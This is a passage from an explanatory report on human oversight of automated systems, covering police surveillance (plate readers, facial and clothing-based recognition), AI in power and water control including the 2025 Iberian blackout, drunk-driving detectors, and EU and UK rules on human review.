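Cancellation also has different results in different places. Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its readers and decided not to hire another supplier (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). Los Angeles police announced on a Friday in July that they would end their contract. Four days later, it emerged that they were negotiating a new one, Los Angeles Council District 13 complained to residents in *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026).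 Fortune (2026) reported that the new agreement would have stronger privacy protections.

The 214 places that left equal about 4% of the communities Flock says it has, so the departures so far haven't much reduced the reach of a nationwide search. A driver from Tempe is still photographed whenever she visits a town that kept its cameras. Some data may also outlast a contract because, according to the Berkeley document, Flock's terms let it permanently keep anonymised data derived from a city's records.

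### From a street in Maine to the border

A record made in one federal database can also affect what happens to someone at a border crossing. In January 2026, ICE sent teams to Maine for an immigration operation, and residents came out to watch and film them. Four residents are now suing. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that an agent phoned one of them, Carlyn Williams, to warn that she could be put on a domestic terrorism watchlist, and then gave her a classification in an investigative database. The classification is blacked out in the public version of the motion.

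According to the motion, this record has already caused border officers to detain Williams and her spouse. The motion concerns entries in two systems, ICE's case-management database and TECS, which border officers use to screen travellers. According to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, the court records show how ICE's data on a person can feed that screening. The border officers presumably saw a warning about Williams without seeing what she did in Maine.

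These are claims in the plaintiffs' motion, and the court has not ruled on them. The government earlier told the judge that a few officers had made "empty threats" contrary to policy, but at least one threat was not empty if the motion is right about the record.

Williams wants the court to order the agencies to archive her records in both systems, remove the classification, and not restore it without an independent, lawful basis. Without the last requirement, somebody could delete the classification and later recreate it from a copy.

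### Arrest in the Moscow metro

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of this one-man demonstration online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his protest.

In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester had violated his right to respect for private life. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, explains that the judgment covers two uses of the technology. Police used retrospective facial recognition to identify the man from photographs, and live facial recognition then helped them find him in the metro. Linking the old photographs to live cameras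 through his name allowed police to arrest him over the protest.

Glukhin couldn't prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to keep a record of its use. The judges inferred that they had from how quickly they identified him and from the government's failure to deny it. The police had apparently identified him correctly, so a more accurate system would not have protected him.

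The judgment had little practical effect. Russia had already left the human rights convention, and Tracol notes that Russian police still use face recognition in the metro.

### Do people stay away from protests?

The European judges warned that using the technology against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect, leading others to keep quiet or stay at home. The fear is reasonable, but the effect is hard to measure because logs don't include people who stay at home.

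Some of the most direct evidence comes from the Maine case. Williams and her spouse say they have stopped observing immigration operations completely, and the other two plaintiffs say they do less of it or take precautions. As plaintiffs, all four have a reason to emphasise the harm. They also say agents threatened observers and led some of them to their own homes. Their experience shows that linked records make intimidation easier, since an agent who can look up a plate can find the owner's address. It doesn't show what cameras and databases would do by themselves, because anybody might stop observing after being threatened that way.

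In Xinjiang, many people told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours or online. The effect there was clearly strong, but the penalty was indefinite detention, so these accounts don't show that a plate reader in Ohio would have a similar effect on people marching past it.

More than 50 federal, state and local agencies ran license plate searches connected with protests, according to 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country*. The No Kings marches of June and October 2025 still drew very large crowds, but this is weak evidence that surveillance doesn't deter protesters. EFF published the search logs only in November, so most marchers couldn't have known about the searches. The crowds might also have been larger without any surveillance. A better test would compare turnout at similar events with and without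 announced cameras, and ask people who stayed away why they did.

### Following people without their faces

Police can follow someone on video without seeing their face. Lartey reported that Veritone, an American company, sells a tool called Track that finds people in video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, but not skin colour. It can follow people when facial recognition fails because they are wearing masks or have their backs to the camera.

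Such tools generally work like face recognition, except that the network computes a template from the whole figure. Systems that accept plain-language searches usually add another network, trained so that a phrase such as "man with a red rucksack" produces numbers close to those of matching pictures. The software can then rank the figures in hours of video by how well they fit the phrase. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told reporters that Flock now lets police search its cameras for keywords and people.

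Clothing identifies people much less precisely than faces do. If one person in 500 fits a description and 10,000 people pass the cameras, about 20 innocent people will fit it. A reviewer can exclude many of them by checking times and places, but two people wearing the same team's shirt at a football match may be impossible to tell apart. People also change their clothes, so a description is often useless by the next day.

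Linking overcomes much of this weakness. Suppose police want to identify a masked woman at a demonstration. They follow her green coat from camera to camera until she reaches a car park, then read the plate of the car she gets into. The vehicle registry supplies a name and address, so the police have identified her, or at least the car's owner, without using facial recognition.

Most laws on police identification technology cover biometric data, and Lartey reports that Track avoids them because its makers don't class hair and clothing as biometric. In New Orleans, for example, the rule requiring trained examiners probably wouldn't apply to a search for a green coat, even though that search is more likely than a face search to pick out the wrong person. There are good reasons to treat faces more strictly, since people can't change them as they change their clothes, but a city that restricts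 only facial recognition gives its police a reason to buy the less reliable tool.

Software can also pick out a car without a watchlist, a description or a face match. According to Laperruque, the US Border Patrol uses AI to look for suspicious driving patterns in plate-reader data and stops the drivers the software flags. A wrongly flagged driver has no false match to disprove, because the plate readers recorded the car and its route correctly.

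## What happens when AI controls power, water and vehicles?

A driver whom the Border Patrol stops by mistake can at least talk to an officer. When a computer opens a valve or disconnects a power station, usually nobody reviews the action first, and sometimes there isn't time to. Engineers call the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and power lines, operational technology. These computers acted automatically long before anyone added AI.

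### A pump and a water tank

A sensor measures the water level in a town's tank. A controller, a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a target and signals an actuator, the part that moves something, in this case a pump motor. The pump runs, the level changes and the sensor measures it again. This cycle is called a control loop, and it can repeat many times a second. An operator watches many such loops on a screen, changes the targets when necessary and can take over by hand. The operator doesn't approve each pump start, so he is "on the loop", like the guard who had five seconds to stop a shop door from locking.

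Many plants also have protection rules, which override the controller in an emergency. A rule might stop the pump once the level has been above 4.8 metres for two seconds. An engineer can test this completely. If the sensor reports the level as one of 4,096 values, she can feed in all of them and check that the pump stops when it should. (The two-second delay adds some more cases, but not many.)

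A machine-learning model might control a pump using 20 sensor readings, including pressures and flows. If each reading has 4,096 possible values, there are 4,096²⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁷², so engineers can test only a tiny sample. The model may do very well on that sample and still behave strangely in conditions missing from its training data.

Suppose dirt makes the level sensor read ten centimetres low. The protection rule will stop the pump at 4.9 metres instead of 4.8. The engineer can predict this error and leave room for it at the top of the tank. A model trained on past data might treat the low reading as a sign of heavy demand and pump harder. The size of its error depends on patterns in the data that nobody chose. Even with perfect sensors, a new housing estate could change the town's water use enough to make the model unreliable.

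However, a complete test shows only that the rule does what the engineer specified. If she specified the wrong level, the tank can overflow even though the rule passed the test.

### What nine security agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles for infrastructure owners. They should understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need it for the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

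The agencies' bluntest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. One reason is that these models can make up plausible but false information. The agencies note elsewhere that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input doesn't always produce the same response. A more accurate model would make up less, but an engineer would still struggle to certify a safety device that might not respond the same way each time.

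For other kinds of AI, the advice depends on whether the system recommends changes or makes them itself. Staff can put a recommendation through the plant's normal approval process. A system that adjusts equipment itself is riskier because a problem can get worse before the operator notices it. The agencies want owners to limit this kind of control when no human is in the loop, and to add points where a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

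CISA and its partners also want every AI-run process to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, with the limits that trigger the switch set in advance. Manual control works only if somebody still knows how to run the plant by hand. They recognise that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, and suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

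The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure. The agencies say international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and they don't know whether current tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial plants. The International Society of Automation (2025), an engineering body, has proposed "bright-line criteria" for which uses of AI are acceptable in industrial control.

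### Mostly advice so far

Grid companies mainly use AI to forecast and recommend. Utilities use it to predict demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025), from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as decision support that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. PJM, another large US grid operator, held its first summit on applying AI to its work only in October 2026 (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

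Direct control exists on a smaller scale. According to CISA, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department is also funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators.

In practice, there can be little difference between an AI that advises operators and one that controls the system. A white paper quoted by the American Public Power Association argues that running a grid in real time demands more and more attention and knowledge from operators, which leads many to consider AI. But an overloaded operator may be more likely to accept an AI's recommendation without checking it.

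It may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the operator checked the AI's advice. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it and why. If so, a utility investigating a failure couldn't tell whether the advice was bad or the operator misused good advice. New York's auditors have cited a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

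### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power, in some parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. AI did not cause the blackout and isn't among the root causes in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators. A Spanish government inquiry ruled out a cyberattack, the trade publication Enlit reported. But investigators timed the failure precisely enough to show how long a person would have had to approve an emergency action.

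| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
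| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France goes and the system collapses |

The cause was excessive voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it holds the voltage down. The Granada transformer was absorbing reactive power when it disconnected, and the voltage at its transmission substation then rose from below 418 kilovolts to 424, according to REE's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account. As more plants disconnected, they stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and disconnected others.

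Spain had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could counter this by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected. Staff had switched some of the others off minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. They had to decide on and carry out each reconnection by hand, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that they didn't have time.

An operator can approve an action in time only if

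time to raise the alarm + time to read it + time to decide + time to switch < time until it is too late

Suppose these four steps take 2, 5, 15 and 5 seconds. The total of 27 seconds is quick for a decision affecting a national grid, but Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid about 22 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected, and only three seconds after the first plant near Badajoz did.

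If the operator had started at 12:32:00, he would have had 79 seconds, enough for two such decisions in a row. But the main grid's voltage was then below 420 kilovolts, the usual European limit, so he had little reason to suspect an emergency. More than five months later, investigators still didn't know why several of the plants had disconnected, as Jones (2025) reported in *Report reveals timeline of Iberia blackout catastrophe*. No operator could have worked that out in 22 seconds, so if the rules had required his approval, he would have had to give it without checking or finish checking too late.

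### Simple automation would have been faster

The investigators recommended automatic control of the reactors, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives the technical case for it. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid EPRI, a US research institute, for the review. Both companies stand to benefit from criticism of the grid operator, but the official panel reached the same conclusion about the reactors.

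According to EPRI, control-room staff carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. The software that warns operators about unstable conditions typically runs every five or ten minutes, so a burst of switching can make its latest analysis out of date. EPRI didn't know which tools the Spanish control room had.

France switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 devices switched themselves in quick succession, which helped to prevent a collapse. Nobody could have approved 35 actions in that time. The French and Swedish schemes use local controllers that respond to high or low voltage, so a fast response doesn't necessarily require AI.

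Automatic reactors alone might not have prevented the Spanish grid's collapse. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but those reserves depend on how much equipment is available as well as how fast it switches.

Automation also caused much of the damage. Protection devices at some plants disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. This protected each plant's equipment but made the voltage problem worse for everybody else. The grid's emergency system then cut off customers, as it is designed to do when there is too little generation. Cutting demand raises voltage, so according to REE this spread the problem to the north of the country. REE has a reason to emphasise the power plants' failings, and it insists that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's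 *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). But the panel also found that the emergency system couldn't stop this kind of collapse.

These were all fixed rules of a kind that engineers can test completely, but testing each device separately wouldn't have shown what hundreds of them would do together.

### Cars that detect a drunk driver

In 2021 the US Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. It must work passively, so the driver won't have to blow into a tube.

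The final rule was due by 15 November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA told Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that it was committed to issuing a rule, but gave no date. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off money for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). NHTSA is therefore still required to write the rule, but carmakers don't yet have one to follow.

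NHTSA says the technology for detecting impaired drivers isn't ready. Developers are working on sensors that measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, and on cameras and software that infer impairment from eye movements, facial features and swerving. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal limit. The agency knows of no technology that anyone claims is close to 99.9% accurate.

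Cost is a smaller obstacle. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, puts the cost at a few dollars per car for software that uses existing cameras, or $150 to $200 at first for a breath sensor.

### How many sober drivers would it stop?

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, or 620 million a day. If every car had a detector that wrongly stopped sober drivers on 0.1% of trips, there would be about 620,000 wrongful stops a day, or 227 million a year. A sober driver who makes three trips a day would be stopped about once a year.

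NHTSA gives a lower figure of "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year at 99.9% accuracy, but doesn't show its calculation. It may be assuming that fewer trips are at risk of an error, since errors are most likely near the legal limit and most drivers have drunk nothing.

The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. If the detector caught 99.9% of those, it would stop about 127 million impaired trips and 227 million sober ones. Nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober because sober trips are so much more common, just as most camera alerts can be wrong when few of the people walking past are wanted. For nine out of ten stops to be correct, the detector could wrongly stop only about one sober driver in 16,000.

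The benefits could also be very large. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in the US in 2023, about 30% of all road deaths. Such crashes killed 11,904 in 2024, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

We can compare the two using NHTSA's value of about $14.1 million for each death. If detectors in every car prevented half of the 2024 deaths, the benefit would be about $84 billion a year, or $370 for each of the 227 million wrongful refusals. Most of those refusals would mean a delay or a taxi fare for the driver, so a detector this accurate would probably be worth having. The injuries it would prevent, which this estimate leaves out, strengthen the case. But if it wrongly stopped 1% of sober drivers, the benefit would fall to $37 per refusal. Our three-trips-a-day driver would be stuck about 11 times a year, and people would start looking for ways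 to disable the detector.

An average also doesn't show the worst cases, such as a car wrongly blocking a sober driver who is taking someone to hospital or escaping an attacker. An emergency override would help these drivers, but drunk drivers could use it too. The law allows a car to limit driving instead of preventing it, so one compromise might be to let the driver continue at low speed.

Deciding whether to stop a suspected drunk driver is harder once the car is moving, because a false alarm on a motorway could kill a sober driver. NHTSA thinks that preventing a parked car from moving is likely to work, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences.

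NHTSA is right not to require detectors that don't work, though delay also does harm, since drink-driving kills about 12,000 people a year. In the meantime, the case for ignition interlocks is stronger. These make people with drink-driving convictions take a breath test before the car will start, and the agency considers them proven. Convicted drivers are much more likely than average to have been drinking, so a larger share of the refusals to start will be correct.

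### When is it safer not to wait?

The choice between acting at once and asking a person depends on what the delay costs and how much the person adds. Let p be the chance that the alarm is right, H the harm that happens if the system waits, C the harm of acting on a false alarm, and r the share of false alarms that the person would catch. If the person approves every correct alarm, acting at once is safer when

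p × H > (1 − p) × r × C

Suppose a grid's voltage alarm is right only one time in ten, and the operator would catch every false alarm but respond too late to prevent a real collapse. If connecting a reactor unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and a collapse does 1,000, the expected harm is 100 units from waiting for the operator and 0.9 from acting immediately, so the system should act immediately. Connecting a reactor by mistake does some harm because it lowers the voltage, but staff can normally disconnect it again.

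For the passenger at the ferry port, a short delay does almost no harm because an officer can compare the photographs while she walks. H is close to zero, so even a mediocre reviewer is worth having. With a moving car, C may be someone's life, and a warning is safer than an abrupt stop unless the system's confidence is extremely high.

If nobody has time to decide during an emergency, people have to choose beforehand what triggers the action and how long the system should wait in case the reading is only a spike. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while some power plants only had to stay connected up to that same level. This left almost no margin between permitted operation and a disconnection.

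Designers also have to decide what the equipment should do if the system fails. Switching everything off is often the wrong answer. A power station that disconnects may be safe while the grid around it collapses, and a pump that stops can't flood a tank but may leave a hospital without water. A car that won't start when its sensor breaks could strand a sober driver far from help.

Finally, someone needs clear authority to overrule the system or switch it off, as with other automated systems. EPRI reviewed recordings that Endesa supplied of calls between control rooms on the day of the blackout. Staff at the grid operator knew that southern Spain was short of plants that could control voltage, and said the market's order for choosing power stations was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings don't show whether the staff thought they were allowed to depart from that order.

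## What human review does the law require?

A control-room operator needs clear authority to overrule a system, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires this for many risky kinds of AI. But that part of the Act doesn't apply until December 2027, and countries can exempt their police from its strictest check. Britain has no law specific to facial recognition yet, so police there rely on general powers and their own policies, within the limits of human rights and data protection law. American rules differ from city to city, and the Constitution is the main limit on wrongful arrests.

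### The EU's ban on live searches by police

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Live facial recognition is the main example. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

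The ban has three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to somebody's life or safety. They may also look for a suspect in a crime listed in an annex to the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the copy of the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The annex includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not burglary, shoplifting or fraud.

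The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls these exceptions narrow, while Tracol calls them broad. They are narrow compared with police practice in London. The Metropolitan Police use watchlists of 10,000 people or more, including some who are listed only because a court has put conditions on them, and much of that would be illegal in the EU. Each EU country must pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and it can allow fewer.

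Police then need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. According to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company, the court or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence, that the search is necessary and proportionate and covers no more time, space or people than it has to. In an emergency, police can start before applying, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the application is refused, they must stop and delete the data. This is a serious check on whether police can use the cameras, but the court or authority does not see the alerts that follow.

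For those, the Act instead forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person if it rests solely on the system's output. An arrest clearly has such an effect, but a brief stop to ask somebody's name, which is what usually follows a false alert in London, may not. The Act also doesn't say how much an officer has to add to the output before a decision no longer rests "solely" on it.

### Searching stored images

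Police in 16 EU countries already use biometric software to search stored images after a crime, by Tracol's count. The AI Act allows this but classes the software as high-risk. Under Article 26, police can't run untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. They also can't make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the search result, according to Springlex's copy of the law.

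Article 26 also requires approval for these searches, within 48 hours. But police don't need approval when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. This exception covers a detective with a picture of an unknown thief, so many ordinary searches will need no approval.

Under the Act, a search is retrospective rather than live if it happens after a "significant delay", but as Tracol points out, the Act doesn't define that term. Short delays count as real time, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute. Running a whole day's recordings from a busy square through the software overnight would presumably count as retrospective, even though it could scan as many faces as a live camera. The rule against untargeted searches should prevent such a search.

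### Two people and a stop button

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The maker must supply the system in a form that allows them to do this.

Article 14 also requires that human overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A maker could arguably meet this requirement by including a paragraph about the bias in the manual. Awareness is unlikely to help much, though, if Green is right that the bias often persists despite training and explicit instructions.

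Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, one of them can be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

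How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means. Someone who judges the faces afresh is likely to catch more mistakes than someone who knows a colleague has already approved the match. The natural reading is that the second person shouldn't see the first one's answer, but the Act doesn't state this, and two log entries a few seconds apart wouldn't show whether the second person had seen it.

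The larger problem is that EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the main users of this technology, from the two-person rule if it considers the rule disproportionate. There is a reasonable case for an exemption at a live camera, where the person may be gone before a second officer has looked. But the exemption isn't limited to urgent cases, so a country could also waive the rule for searches of last month's footage, when a second opinion would take a few minutes.

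### Power, water and traffic

The Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its recitals give the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely to improve performance or automate a task doesn't qualify. A model that runs a town's water pump to save electricity would therefore have no safety function, even though a mistake could flood the tank. The original definition also covered systems whose failure would endanger people or property, so it might well have included this model. The change gives makers an incentive to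 describe their products as efficiency tools.

For a system that qualifies, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. The oversight must suit the risks, the context and how autonomous the system is, and the operator must be able to intervene or stop it. An AI that reconnected a reactor to the Spanish grid within a second could comply, even though nobody could have approved the action in time.

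### Which EU rules apply now

| Use of AI | What people must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Live police identification in public | A court or independent authority approves each use; no adverse legal decision solely on the output | 2 February 2025 |
| Police searches of stored images | An authority approves some searches; no adverse legal decision solely on the output | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification generally | Two people verify each match, unless the law exempts the user | 2 December 2027 |
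| Safety components in power, water and traffic | Operators can monitor, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The later dates come from *Article 14* and *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU published the regulation postponing them in its official journal on 24 July, nine days before that date.

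Its stated reason is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready on time. That is a fair reason to delay duties on makers, who would otherwise have had to guess how to comply. But police don't need a technical standard to follow the rule against arresting people solely because of a retrospective match, so it is a poor reason to delay that rule.

The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation also lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. They could use such data to check whether their reviewers miss more false alerts for some groups than for others.

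### When a score counts as the decision

Europe's data protection rules are older and already apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision or a law authorises it. Even then, the person usually has a right to ask for a human to step in. A separate directive imposes a similar rule on police.

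European data protection authorities say in their guidance on the GDPR that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". They say oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a different way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave somebody a poor score, and a bank then refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges were worried that there would otherwise be a gap in the law. The agency would owe the customer no explanation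 because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A company that sends shops facial recognition alerts is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If shop assistants nearly always ask the flagged customer to leave, a court might decide that the alert itself counted as the decision. This is untested, and a court would also have to find that being made to leave a shop affects somebody as seriously as being refused a loan.

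The same test would be harder to apply to police. In London about 99.5% of alerts are correct, so even careful officers would accept nearly all of them, and a 99% acceptance rate would not by itself show that officers draw too strongly on the machine. The share of false alerts that officers reject would be much better evidence of whether they are really deciding.

### The United Kingdom's first ruling, in 2020

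British courts have mainly asked whether the police have clear enough rules. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was within range of South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras while shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because there was no clear guidance on where police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist, which left officers with too much discretion. But the court also held that the police had used the technology proportionately, as Tracol notes. The police did not appeal, and they still use facial recognition.

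The court found that the police had failed to meet their legal duty to consider equality because they had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The police had relied partly on an officer always looking at a match before anybody acted. The judges replied that this check did not meet that duty and that people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify somebody.

### Thompson and Carlo

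The second case came from Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police wrongly stopped in 2024, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They challenged the policy the force adopted that September. Two High Court judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

The claimants argued that the policy still left officers too free to choose why, where and against whom to use the cameras. The judges found that it contained real limits, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Police may use live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. The force identifies crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London, scoring each one on three years of crime data, and selecting those in the top 25% for their police area (Page, 2026, *The legality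 of police live facial recognition policy*).

Officers can also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants said could mean almost anything. The judges read it as the force's collective knowledge and called the system "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch.

This seems right as an answer to the question the court was asked, but a clear rule can still allow a great deal. A quarter of the hexagons in each area will be in the top quarter however far crime falls. Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that police could use the cameras across the vast majority of London (*Facial recognition fight*). The court refused to admit the expert's reports because they addressed how widely police could use the cameras, which didn't settle whether the policy was lawful.

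The claimants did not ask the judges whether the policy was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified scanning so many people. The 2020 ruling considered proportionality, but for a much smaller operation in South Wales. London's cameras scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, by Big Brother Watch's count.

The judges left several other questions unanswered. The claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" racial discrimination, and the court declined to speculate about permanent cameras like those in Croydon. The judges agreed that police may have used the same watchlist at two places, which would cast doubt on whether the force builds a list for each deployment. But the case was about the policy itself, not whether officers followed it. In *Just saying*, Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues ask who will check that officers follow it in future, and in particular who will make sure they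 have reasonable suspicion before they stop or arrest somebody after a match.

Thompson said after the judgment that he planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. The force had already paid him a settlement for the stop.

### What British law asks of the officer

The safeguards the High Court relied on mostly apply before the cameras are switched on, when senior officers decide where to deploy them and whether doing so is proportionate. The policy does require an officer to assess whether each alert is viable, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, but no statute sets out how this must be done.

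General police law partly fills this gap. An officer needs no special power to approach anyone and ask their name, and the person can refuse to answer. To arrest someone without a warrant, the officer must personally suspect them of an offence and have reasonable grounds for that suspicion.

A computer record can supply those grounds. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), police arrested a man after a number-plate check returned a warning about a gun, which he didn't have. The Court of Appeal held that an entry on the police computer will usually be enough to justify an officer's suspicion, though the officer may have to ask more questions first if the situation isn't urgent. A face match is weaker evidence than a plate an officer has read correctly, and a court might treat it differently. But *Hough* suggests that British law doesn't automatically require corroboration.

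### The planned UK framework

The government wants to replace this mixture with a statute. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, it promised an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology in extreme cases. Police software would need rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Police would have one legal code of practice, and businesses such as shops would have another. The framework would also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

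Another promise is a law to make police use "intelligence led", so that officers use the cameras only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This may restrict them very little, because someone from a watchlist of 17,000 could be in almost any busy London street. In evidence to the High Court, quoted by Oswald and colleagues, the Equality and Human Rights Commission said that deployments had correctly identified 0.06% of the watchlist on average, or about ten people from a list that size. The police could satisfy the new rule by expecting to find those ten, without removing anyone else from the list.

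The Home Office also praises the use of the cameras at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The other 79 were apparently not in breach of anything. The government evidently doesn't expect its new law to end such stops.

None of the promised measures sets a standard for checking an alert. The closest thing to one in the announcement is a quote from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision". The Police Reform Bill may provide the details, but the government had not yet put it before Parliament by mid-November.

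William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both, supports the plan. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists questions the plan leaves open. He asks which safeguards will be in the law itself and which only in the code, and how to measure necessity and proportionality. He asks who will judge whether a technology works and is acceptable, where national standards will come from and how the government will enforce the rules against businesses. He also asks whether the watchdog will have enough money and what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice. The last question matters most for human review, because a police force could call almost any review meaningful.

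### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

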